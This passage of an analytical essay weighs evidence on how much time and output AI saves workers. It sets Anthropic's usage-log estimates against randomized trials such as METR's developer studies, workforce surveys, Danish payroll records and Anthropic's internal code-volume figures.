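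Workers with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email; the earlier average was 11.7 hours. Dillon and colleagues estimated that people who used the tool in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours, or 31 percent. That estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time, because it attributes all of the gain to regular users. In a November 2025 revision, they instead reported a saving of two hours among workers who used the tool in the second half of the trial, who made up 80 percent of those with access.

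A saving of 2 to 3.6 hours is 5 to 9 percent of a 40-hour week. Anthropic's original national estimate implies about 3.6 hours for the average US worker (weighted by wages), because it applies a fivefold speed-up to roughly four and a half hours of the week. Regular users in the Copilot trial may have saved that much on email alone. But they were office workers at firms that wanted to be early adopters, and the tool didn't noticeably change how long they spent in meetings or how many documents they completed. They gained almost four hours a week of uninterrupted time away from email, but the records don't show what they produced during that time.

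As Cui and colleagues point out, the customer-support study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond relied on a staggered rollout, not a randomized experiment. Some support agents received an AI assistant earlier than others. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) gives the study's average productivity gain as 14 to 15 percent, and 34 percent for novices. These estimates are right only if productivity in the early and late groups would have changed in the same way without AI.

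Even so, a comparison group like this is much better than none. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* reviews studies of AI scribes, which listen to medical visits and draft the notes. In a group of 3,442 physicians, time spent on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit among users, but also fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among non-users. Based on users alone, AI would appear to save 0.5 minutes per visit, but subtracting the decline among non-users reduces that estimate to 0.2 minutes.

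### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues at METR tested AI on real work. They asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list bug fixes and new features their projects needed, and to predict how long each would take with and without AI. They then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the developers listed the tasks first, having access to AI could not inflate the results by leading them to split up tasks or add easy ones.

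The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks that took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterward they still thought it had saved 20 percent. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39 percent, and machine learning experts had predicted 38 percent.

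The developers were much better at predicting which tasks would take longest, and their forecasts had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times. Like AI judges, they could rank tasks well and still misjudge the time saved.

Becker and colleagues looked into 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, and they already knew the code so well that it was hard for AI to help. The projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

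Some developers may also have done more than the task required. Developers wrote 47 percent more lines of code per hour of predicted work when they could use AI. But those who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others. The trial also measured the effect of being allowed to use AI, not of using it. In the screen recordings that METR labeled, developers did not use AI in about 16 percent of the tasks that allowed it.

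The slowdown is good evidence about these developers and early-2025 tools, but much weaker evidence about small new projects or unfamiliar code, where Becker and colleagues say AI could still save a lot of time.

### The follow-up that developers avoided

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It cut the pay to $50 an hour. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported these raw estimates:

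| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero, but METR was more concerned about the people and tasks missing from the experiment. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

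Task selection leads this kind of trial to underestimate the time AI saves, whereas it leads usage logs to overestimate it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI cuts the time for three of them by 80 percent and makes no difference to the rest. If she uses AI only for those three, the logs show an 80 percent saving. A trial that includes all ten tasks would find a saving of 24 percent, but if she withheld those three from the trial, it would find no saving.

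Parallel agents also made the reported times less reliable, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

METR concludes that AI was probably speeding up developers by early 2026 and that the raw estimates are likely lower bounds, but it considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the gain. Lower pay probably contributed to the selection problem, but METR thinks the main cause was that developers expected more from AI.

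An independent reanalysis of METR's public data estimated that AI reduced task time by 6 percent overall. The saving was 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the others. The developer with the largest estimated gain saved 25 percent, a speed-up of only 1.3x. A rough adjustment, which assumed that half of the data was missing and resembled the tasks and developers with the largest gains, raised the overall saving to 20 percent. None of these figures came with a confidence interval, and the participants' data can't be used to determine how much the missing developers would have gained.

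### Recent experiments beyond coding speed

Other field experiments with developers have also had mixed results. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites trials that found no significant change in merged pull requests and one that found a significant increase.

Outside software, the effect depends on the task. Klier (2026), in *Faster, Higher, Stronger?*, reports an experiment with 128 employees of a multinational industrial company. AI made them faster at finding information, presenting it and creating new material. It improved quality on the presentation and creation tasks but lowered it on the information search. A method that measures only time would record a gain for all three tasks.

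AI can also help people do work they otherwise couldn't. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) tested 673 final-year IT apprentices at German vocational schools. On tasks beyond their training, access to AI raised their productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points. Time saved is a poor measure of this gain, because an apprentice working alone might never have finished. The professional baseline that Anthropic's judge uses doesn't capture the gain either.

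In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues had 573 consultants attempt data science tasks outside their skill sets. Those with ChatGPT scored higher than the others, but lower than expert data scientists. Afterward, they were no better at answering technical questions without it. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem. AI again improved performance, and less educated people gained the most. Average gains may therefore change as different groups of workers adopt AI.

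A large saving on one task can be a small saving over a whole day, as with medical notes. In a simulation, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that AI scribes cut the share of a visit spent on documentation from 36 to 11 percent but did not significantly shorten visits. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, an observational study, found that scribes cut documentation time by 28 percent. If doctors used a scribe for all 20 patients in an eight-hour shift, that would save about 24 minutes, or 5 percent of the shift.

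### Time savings and rises in output

Anthropic compares its 80 percent estimate with smaller "time savings" of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent in earlier trials. These figures match the studies by Peng and colleagues, Noy and Zhang, Cui and colleagues, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, respectively. Only the 56 and 40 percent figures are time savings. The 26 percent is a rise in completed pull requests, and the 14 percent is a rise in customer problems solved per hour, from a study that was not randomized.

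| Study | AI tested | Reported result | Equivalent time saving | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Early Copilot | 56% less time | 56% | 2.3x |
| Noy and Zhang | GPT-3.5 | 40% less time | 40% | 1.7x |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, 2022–23 | 26% more output | 21% | 1.26x |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | GPT-3-era assistant | 14% more output | 12% | 1.14x |
| Becker and colleagues | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 19% more time | −19% | 0.84x |

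The conversion for Cui and colleagues assumes that developers worked the same hours and that pull requests stayed the same size. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can lead people to split their work into smaller pull requests. If it did so here, even the 21 percent would be too high. Converting the figures makes the gap between the experiments and Anthropic's logs slightly wider than it appears in the company's list.

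### Why the logs show larger savings

The studies also ask different questions:

| Study | Access or use | Who chose the tasks | Outcome | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Access | Researchers | Time and quality | One writing task |
| Peng and colleagues | Access | Researchers | Time | One coding task |
| Cui and colleagues | Use | Workers and employers | Output | A week's pull requests |
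| Dillon and colleagues | Both | Workers and employers | Time in each program | Office software over a working week |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Access, by staggered rollout | Customers who needed help | Output per hour | Customer-support work |
| Becker and colleagues | Permission to use AI | Developers, before the coin toss | Time | One coding task |
| Anthropic's logs | Use | Users, knowing they had AI | Estimated time | One conversation |

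Older models can explain part of the gap between the early experiments and the logs, and METR's two trials allow a rough estimate of how much. AI increased the time developers took by 19 percent in the first trial, and reduced it by 18 percent for the ten who returned for the second. That is a 1.45x improvement in speed, if those ten were typical of the original 16. Both estimates are imprecise, and selection probably lowered the estimated speed-up in the second trial. Still, the returning developers' speed-up was 1.2x, which would have to increase another fourfold to reach the 5x in the logs. Model age explains little of this remaining gap, because the second trial and Anthropic's study both covered AI from late 2025.

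Usage logs and experiments measure different things, which could explain the entire gap between their estimates. If AI saved a developer 80 percent of the time on 22.5 percent of the work and nothing on the rest, it would save 18 percent overall. A log that contained only the AI-assisted work would correctly show an 80 percent saving.

But the overall saving would also be 18 percent if AI saved 60 percent on 30 percent of the work. In that case, a log estimate of 80 percent would mean that the judge had doubled the unaided times. The trial's average is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how large the judge's error is.

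Judge error is unlikely to explain the whole gap. To make a true speed-up of 1.2x look like 5x, the judge would have to overestimate the ratio of unaided time to time with AI by a factor of about four. That is well above the typical 2.5-fold spread between the highest and lowest judges in Epoch AI's test. Task selection is probably the largest cause, and judge error adds an unknown amount.

### What experiments miss

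Experiments can underestimate AI's benefits too. Most last only a few weeks or months, so people have little time to learn. In Microsoft's trial, 8.5 percent of the developers with access signed up for Copilot in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5 percent only after reminder emails about five months later. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, but that doesn't rule out learning over a longer period.

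Results also arrive slowly compared with AI progress. The first trial in Cui and colleagues' study began in September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and their paper is dated June 2025. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a rare randomized trial of AI agents outside software. For 17 days in August 2024, Alibaba had 302 customer-service workers supervise an agent on suitable chats and handle the rest themselves, while 345 others handled all their chats themselves. An earlier Alibaba trial of an AI assistant, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), covered 5,940 new service workers but ran for only four weeks.

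Reorganizing a company takes much longer than a typical trial. In the Microsoft 365 trial, Dillon and colleagues found that workers changed what they could control alone, such as email, while meetings stayed much the same. The typical worker had only one close colleague with access to the AI tool. Results weren't significantly different in teams with more access, but even in those teams only 37 percent of coworkers had the tool on average. A trial like this can't show what would happen if a firm gave AI to everyone and redesigned their jobs.

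Tasks that are easy to test are not always typical of real work. Noy and Zhang needed short tasks that they could fully explain to strangers, and they paid bonuses for quality, so participants had good reason to finish quickly and write generically. Noy and Zhang expect the direct gains in the real economy to be somewhat smaller than in their experiment. Workplace trials are more realistic but expensive, and *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) notes that the firms willing to run them tend to be large and well-resourced.

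*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) observes that most workplace trials compare working with AI to working without it. These trials don't measure the gain from replacing one model with a better one, which a forecaster may also want to know. That gain could be much smaller than the gain from having AI at all if people already use AI for the tasks it does well.

### Testing the logs and the workers together

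No published study appears to compare an AI judge's estimates from usage logs with randomized results for the same people. Several studies have some of the necessary data. Dillon and colleagues randomly assigned access to an AI tool and recorded when people used it, but they could not read the sessions. METR's transcript study had the sessions and a judge's estimates, but no random assignment.

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combined query logs with sales records for the same employees. A medical-device company had required about 5,000 employees to each send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month, and 31 percent of the queries were repeated or unrelated to work. It then lowered the target to 100, at different times in different branches. The number of queries fell by 30 percent, almost entirely because people sent fewer repeated or off-task ones, and monthly sales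 per sales employee rose by 7 percent. An estimate of AI's benefits based on the number of queries would have shown a decline.

A direct test could extend METR's design to several hundred workers in different occupations. Each worker would list the tasks planned for the coming weeks, including those they would hate to do without AI. Researchers would then randomly choose the weeks in which each person could use AI. Software would track all working time, and graders would check the finished work without knowing whether the worker had used AI. Assigning whole weeks rather than single tasks would also allow for workers who run several AI agents at once.

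An AI judge would read the transcripts from the weeks with AI and, without seeing any measured times, estimate how long the tasks would have taken unaided. Researchers could compare these estimates with how long similar tasks took in the weeks without AI, and check which sessions were for tasks on the original list and which were for extra work.

Suppose the judge estimates that AI saved 12 hours a week, but people finish the listed work only four hours sooner. If the judge overestimated the unaided times by three hours, and another three hours of the credited saving came from tasks that weren't on the list, two hours of the gap remain unexplained. People might have spent those hours checking and correcting AI output outside the logged sessions. With results like these from many occupations, researchers could correct log estimates for each type of work instead of applying one discount to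 all of them.

Such a study would need a lot of data. METR's estimate for its 47 new developers had a confidence interval 24 percentage points wide, and halving that width would take about four times as much data. Participants would also have to be willing to work without AI. An easier version could randomly assign people an older or a newer model, as METR did in its fixed-task pilot, and test whether the logs correctly measure the difference.

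## What surveys and public records show about adoption and time saved

Anthropic's national estimate assumes that within ten years everyone in the US economy will use AI for every task in its sample. Surveys show how far the country is from that level of use. They also help check the size of the time savings, because they cover the whole working week, not just the hours people spend using AI.

### Why adoption figures differ

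In the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25.0 percent of US employers used AI, up from 17.3 percent a year earlier. These figures come from a Census Bureau business survey, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the results. But estimates from around the end of 2025 range from 10 to 69 percent, depending on the question:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| US firms that used AI to produce goods or services | About 10% |
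| US firms that used AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| US workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Firms in four countries that use AI, according to executives | 69% |

The first two figures differ because the Census Bureau changed the wording of its question. Until November 2025, it asked firms whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes how the bureau then changed the phrase to "any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the change raised measured adoption from about 10 to about 18 percent. In October 2026, an executive order led the bureau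 to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The share of firms answering yes slipped from 24.6 to 24.2 percent, then rose to 25.0, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many firms.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, gives both the 18 percent and the 32 percent figures. The higher one weights each firm by its number of employees. Suppose nine firms have ten employees each and a tenth has 90. If only the tenth uses AI, the unweighted rate is 10 percent and the weighted rate is 50 percent. The weighted figure is higher in the paper because large firms are more likely to use AI. Willison's averages for the six surveys to early October 2026 put use at about 41 percent among firms with at least 250 employees, compared with 21 to 24 percent among those with fewer than 50.

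The worker figure comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Its question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). By that measure, adoption was about 41 percent in November 2025 (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). The question sets no minimum amount of use, so someone who drafts an occasional email with a chatbot can answer yes. Someone who uses a personal account without the employer's knowledge can also answer yes.

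The 69 percent figure comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The survey differs from the Census Bureau's in its countries, respondents and questions, and any of these could explain the gap. Counts of firms using AI are a poor guide to growth because a firm with one occasional user counts the same as a firm where everyone uses AI all day.

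### From trying AI to relying on it

Many people who use AI at work use it for only a small part of the week. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 20,275 US workers in summer 2026. About 45 percent used AI for work at least once a month, and another 10 percent had tried it only once or twice. A third of all workers said it saved them at least an hour a week. Only 9 percent said it saved them eight hours or more, but that group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

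In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey had used generative AI for work in the previous week. But workers used it in only 6.3 percent of all work hours, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* If users worked the same hours as everyone else, they used AI in about 16 percent of their hours, or a little over six hours of a 40-hour week.

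Anthropic assumes that everyone who performs a task in the logs uses AI for it. They needn't use it for most of the day, and a bricklayer whose tasks never appear in the logs needn't use it at all. The most relevant figure is therefore the share of people doing each task who use AI for it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) measured this by showing workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asking which they regularly did, and then which they used AI for. In most tasks, fewer than half of the people doing the work used AI. A survey of 1,106 US workers by Epoch AI found that this share ranged from 25 percent for maintaining records to 57 percent for designing systems and software.

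These measures of adoption are still generous, because they count a worker who uses AI for one report in ten as a user for that task. In Anthropic's formula, a task with 25 percent adoption would contribute at most a quarter of its full gain.

Bick and colleagues also compared their task data with published chat logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. No two of the four datasets had a correlation above 0.4. Much of the disagreement seems to arise because chats usually don't include the user's occupation, so the AI model that classifies them assigns generic O*NET tasks. More than 15 percent of the ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to occupations with only 2.4 percent of workers. A lawyer who edits a contract with AI is drafting a legal document, but the chat may not make that clear.

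In the chat data, the ten most common tasks made up 46 to 61 percent of AI use, compared with 22 percent in the survey. A calculation like Anthropic's therefore attributes some occupations' gains to others. It could also understate task coverage, because conversations about specific tasks are counted under generic ones, and the specific tasks may then fall below the cutoff for inclusion.

### How the pace of adoption changes yearly growth

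The share of firms using AI in any business function rose by 7.3 percentage points between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026, or about 8 points a year. If that pace continued, every firm would use AI in roughly nine years. The share of workers who had used AI in the previous week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, or about 6 points a year. At that pace, all workers would use it weekly in about ten years. Universal adoption within a decade is therefore conceivable if it means that everyone uses AI for something, but it would probably take longer for everyone to use AI for every suitable task.

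Adoption is unlikely to follow a straight line, however. Technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the most reluctant users remain. Suppose that AI will raise output per hour by Anthropic's 18 log points once everyone uses it, and that the gain is proportional to adoption. The same total can arrive in very different ways:

| Years | Adoption at end of period, steady path | Yearly growth effect | Adoption at end of period, slow start | Yearly growth effect |
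|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 20% | 1.8 points | 5% | 0.45 points |
| 3–4 | 40% | 1.8 points | 20% | 1.35 points |
| 5–6 | 60% | 1.8 points | 55% | 3.15 points |
| 7–8 | 80% | 1.8 points | 88% | 2.97 points |
| 9–10 | 100% | 1.8 points | 100% | 1.08 points |

On the slow-start path, growth is a quarter of the ten-year average in the first two years and almost twice the average in the middle of the decade. A measurement of 0.45 points in the second year would be consistent with both this path and a steady one that adds only 4.5 points in ten years.

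Firms' plans help somewhat in forecasting adoption over short periods. At the beginning of 2025, about 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and adoption at the end of June was in line with that, according to an April note from the Federal Reserve (2026). In the winter survey behind *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms' answers implied 22 percent adoption within six months, and the actual figure between mid-May and late July was 20.6 to 21.8 percent. Nobody has tested such plans over ten years, and they don't show how much of their work firms intend to do with AI.

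### Time saved across all working hours

Suppose ten people each work 40 hours a week, and four of them use AI. Each of those four uses it for work that would take three hours by hand and finishes in 36 minutes, saving 80 percent of the time on that work. That saves each user 2.4 hours, or 6 percent of the week. Across all ten people, the total saving is 9.6 hours out of 400, or 2.4 percent.

The measured figure is close to this. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask people who used generative AI in the previous week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. If everyone else is counted as saving no time, AI saved 1.4 percent of all work hours in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of about half a percentage point a year. Even if people turned every saved hour into output, the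 yearly gain would be well under Anthropic's 1.8 points, although a slow start could explain the difference.

The resemblance to the ten-person example is misleading, though, because those four users spent only 36 minutes each with AI. Users in the survey spent more than six hours. Out of every 100 hours that Americans work, AI assists 6.3 and saves 2.2, so those 6.3 hours contain work that would otherwise have taken about 8.5. Here is what larger time savings would imply for the same 6.3 hours:

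| Time saving on AI-assisted work | Speed-up | Unaided time for the same work | Hours saved per 100 worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% (from the survey) | 1.34x | 8.5 hours | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2x | 12.6 hours | 6.3 |
| 80% | 5x | 31.5 hours | 25.2 |

The 80 percent saving can't apply to all the hours that people describe as AI-assisted. If it did, the last row would be right, and Americans would already be saving more time than Anthropic's formula predicts for the end of the decade.

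Low adoption therefore explains only part of the gap between the survey and Anthropic's estimate. Most of the gap comes from the size of the saving per hour. Anthropic's figure implies gains on about 11 percent of working time, less than twice the 6.3 percent of hours that AI already assists, though the two percentages are not quite comparable because Anthropic weights time by wages and starts from pre-AI job descriptions. The survey's speed-up of 1.34x is a log gain of 0.30, compared with 1.61 for Anthropic's fivefold speed-up. The 0.30 is also at the bottom of the range that Korinek and colleagues use. Applied to 11 percent of working time, it would add about 0.3 percentage points a year over the decade.

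One possible explanation is that people count an hour as AI-assisted even if AI helped with only a few minutes of it. A consultant who spends an hour on a memo and uses a chatbot for five minutes of it might report one assisted hour, while the usage log would contain only the five minutes. The log's 5x and the survey's 1.34x could then both be right, but they would apply to different stretches of work.

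The time saved per hour of AI use also doesn't seem to have grown. Bloomberg Law's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* (2025) reported that the same research team had earlier found workers to be 33 percent more productive in each hour they used AI. The mid-2026 figure is 34 percent. This is surprising because AI models improved a great deal in between. New users may have had work less suited to AI than early users did, which would hide an improvement.

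The survey may also miss the largest gains. Its highest answer is "more than 4" hours, so someone who saves five hours a week gives the same answer as someone who saves 15. In the data from Lazer and colleagues, people with large savings account for much of the total. Counting eight hours for the 9 percent of workers who save at least eight, one hour for the other 24 percent who save at least one, and zero for everyone else gives a minimum average of 0.96 hours, or 2.4 percent of a 40-hour week. High earners save a disproportionate share of the hours, so weighting hours by wages, as Anthropic does, would raise the total further.

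Task substitution probably inflates the answers in both surveys, as it does estimates from usage logs.

### What Danish payroll records add

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 and linked their answers to government payroll records of monthly earnings and hours, which don't depend on anyone's memory. The workers belonged to 11 occupations in which AI chatbots should help most, including software developers, accountants, teachers and journalists.

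Humlum and Vestergaard compared how much earnings and hours changed after ChatGPT's launch for people who adopted chatbots and people who didn't. They compared changes rather than levels because adopters already earned more before the launch. The differences between the groups were centered on zero, and the confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent through December 2024. The result was the same for daily users and for people who said they had become much more productive. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent and reported average time savings of 3 percent, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week.

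This is strong evidence that AI had not changed pay much, but weaker evidence about productivity. If people became 3 percent more productive and a third of that gain went to their pay, their earnings would rise by 1 percent, which neither version can rule out. Larger gains are harder to reconcile with the data. If output per hour rose by 20 percent and a fifth of that went to pay, earnings would rise by 4 percent, twice the limit.

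The result for hours is even easier to reconcile with real time savings, because someone who finishes a report early and starts on another task still works a full day. About 85 percent of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other job tasks. Far fewer did more of the task they had sped up or took more leisure, according to RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary of the paper. Using the saved time for other tasks should raise output, but Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't check this, because their data on firms' finances ended in 2022. They also don't know how valuable the other tasks were.

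AI also created work. About 17 percent of users at workplaces that promoted AI reported entirely new tasks, compared with 8 percent of users elsewhere. Around a third of the new tasks involved reviewing AI output or checking compliance, such as detecting homework that students had written with AI. Even workers who had never used a chatbot reported new tasks. When a teacher spends extra time working out which essays are genuine, a usage log would show only the time the students saved.

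Employers' policies made a large difference to whether workers used chatbots. About 40 percent had used them at workplaces that neither encouraged nor supported it, compared with 93 percent at workplaces that combined encouragement with company chatbots and training. But when Humlum and Vestergaard compared whole workplaces, they found that employment and total wages changed no differently at those that encouraged AI, including for young workers, even though adoption had spread quickly there.

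The one visible change was that adopters were more likely to have switched occupations. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few switched to raise the average. Such moves could raise pay later if they become common, although people often switch occupations because they have found a better-paid job.

The records end before the models in Anthropic's study were released, so they provide little evidence about the agents that many people now use. A more recent US survey also shows little effect on employment. Tabarrok reports that 95.7 percent of firms in the Census Bureau's 2025–26 supplement said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, while 2.3 percent reported an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease.

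### What executives report

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. But if AI saves 2 percent of a firm's hours and employees spread that time over many other tasks, executives are unlikely to notice such a small gain among the usual changes in orders, staff and prices.

On average, the same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent, raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. The productivity gain is just under half a percentage point a year, about the same as the recent yearly rise in the share of hours saved. Anthropic's original estimate would give 5.4 points over three years on the steady path, and just over 2 points even on the slow-start path.

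Executives can see a firm's sales and costs, so they are better placed than individual workers to judge AI's overall effect. However, they may know less about what AI can do. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed used it regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Firms have so far been good at predicting whether they will use AI within six months, but predicting how much it will raise productivity in three years is much harder.

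### Speed and value in METR's survey

Workers who use AI heavily report much larger gains. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made their tasks three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question's wording.

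Task substitution can make gains in speed and value differ. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without it. If nothing else in the week changed, the total speed-up would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x. But the academic's research is no further along, and the website may be worth very little. METR expected many such cases and was surprised that the gap between speed and value wasn't larger.

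Value is closer to what a growth forecast needs, but people find it hard to estimate. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI. It also asked what fraction of their work's value they could have produced without it. Someone who would need two months without AI to match one month's output with it should answer one half to the second question. The two answers often disagreed by more than METR had expected.

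Seven people gave answers of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group. They knew how badly developers in METR's 2025 experiment had misjudged their own speed, so they may have corrected for the usual optimism, or overcorrected. They may also do work that AI helps with less.

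The respondents are not typical even of technical workers. METR found many of them through GitHub, social media and its staff's professional contacts, and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed took part, so respondents may be unusually interested in AI. Anthropic similarly warns that the respondents to its own survey were active Claude users willing to take a survey. Their average rating corresponded to "substantially more productive", but 42 percent gave no clear indication of any effect on productivity.

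As with AI judges, the trend over time is somewhat more useful than the level. In early 2026, the median respondent put the value gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. But the 2025 figure was recalled about a year later, and people who believe AI has improved quickly may remember that year's gain as smaller than it seemed at the time.

### Why Anthropic's staff report larger savings

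Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its staff and to the American public in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 percent of US adults who use AI at work said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59 percent of Anthropic's staff. That is a saving of at least 75 percent, close to the 80 percent average in the company's original study of Claude conversations. The comparison concerns tasks that AI is well suited to, so the tasks are selected in much the same way as those in the logs. Even so, about three quarters of the American users reported a smaller saving.

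These answers have a large effect on growth forecasts. Anthropic's researchers entered each person's survey answers into the model by Korinek and colleagues to calculate the implied US GDP growth rate for 2030. The Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) reports a median of 5.4 percent for US adults and 17.1 percent for staff. Answers about time savings contributed more to that gap than any others, including those about how soon AI will be able to do particular tasks.

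Staff may simply save more time. Many of them write software, which suits AI well, and they work at a company that has reorganized itself around AI agents and have had more practice than most people. Sacher and colleagues favor this kind of explanation. Both groups drew almost the same connection between AI doing more of their own work and higher unemployment, which suggests that they differ in their experience of AI rather than in their theories of the labor market.

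But people who think highly of AI are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and employees have reasons to believe in their company's product. The survey would look the same if they overestimated the savings. Their daily experience doesn't guarantee accurate estimates, since the developers in METR's experiment also had recent, firsthand experience of the tasks they misjudged.

The two surveys also differed in ways that could affect the comparison. Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the US population. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own employees and didn't weight the results. The public could answer "don't know", as 12 to 21 percent did on each question, and the researchers excluded those answers. Employees could only skip a question. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September,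 the median implied growth rate was 5.6 percent. The public's answers are therefore fairly stable, though they could still be wrong.

Comparing Anthropic's programmers with programmers elsewhere who use the same models would remove some of the differences in tasks and tools. But the comparison would still rely on both groups' guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI. Researchers would have to time the same kinds of work with and without AI in both groups to tell whether one group saves more time or overestimates its savings more.

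## What happens to output in companies that use AI heavily

If the large time savings in usage logs turn into output anywhere, it should be at companies where almost everyone uses AI. Anthropic is the best-documented case. In a 2026 report on AI's role in its own research, the company said that its contributors produced, on average, eight times as much code per day from April to June 2026 as they had in 2021–2024.

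### Eight times as much code

The figure is the number of lines of code Anthropic accepted into its projects, divided by the number of people who had contributed any in the previous twelve months. It is a mean, so the typical contributor's increase could be smaller. Most of the growth is recent, with code per contributor rising from 2.5 times the earlier level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

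Lines of code are a poor measure of value, because a 300-line program is no more useful than a 100-line program that does the same job. Writing more code also doesn't necessarily speed up research, which requires choosing a question, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Anthropic called the 8x figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The State of AI, a website that covers the industry. In an internal poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers and researchers had reported a gain of 50 percent.

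### From code to research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to infer the gain in research from the gain in code in a July 2026 note. He defined a twofold gain as AI being as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast. He started from four assumptions:

- A new line of code is worth as much as an old one.
- Coding took up half of researchers' time before AI, which is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable.
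- AI speeds up nothing except coding.
- Researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research.

If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is one, research output is multiplied by 8 raised to the power of coding's share of researchers' time. With coding at half of their time, the gain is √8, or about 2.8x. It would be 2x if coding took up a third of their time and 4.3x if it took up 70 percent.

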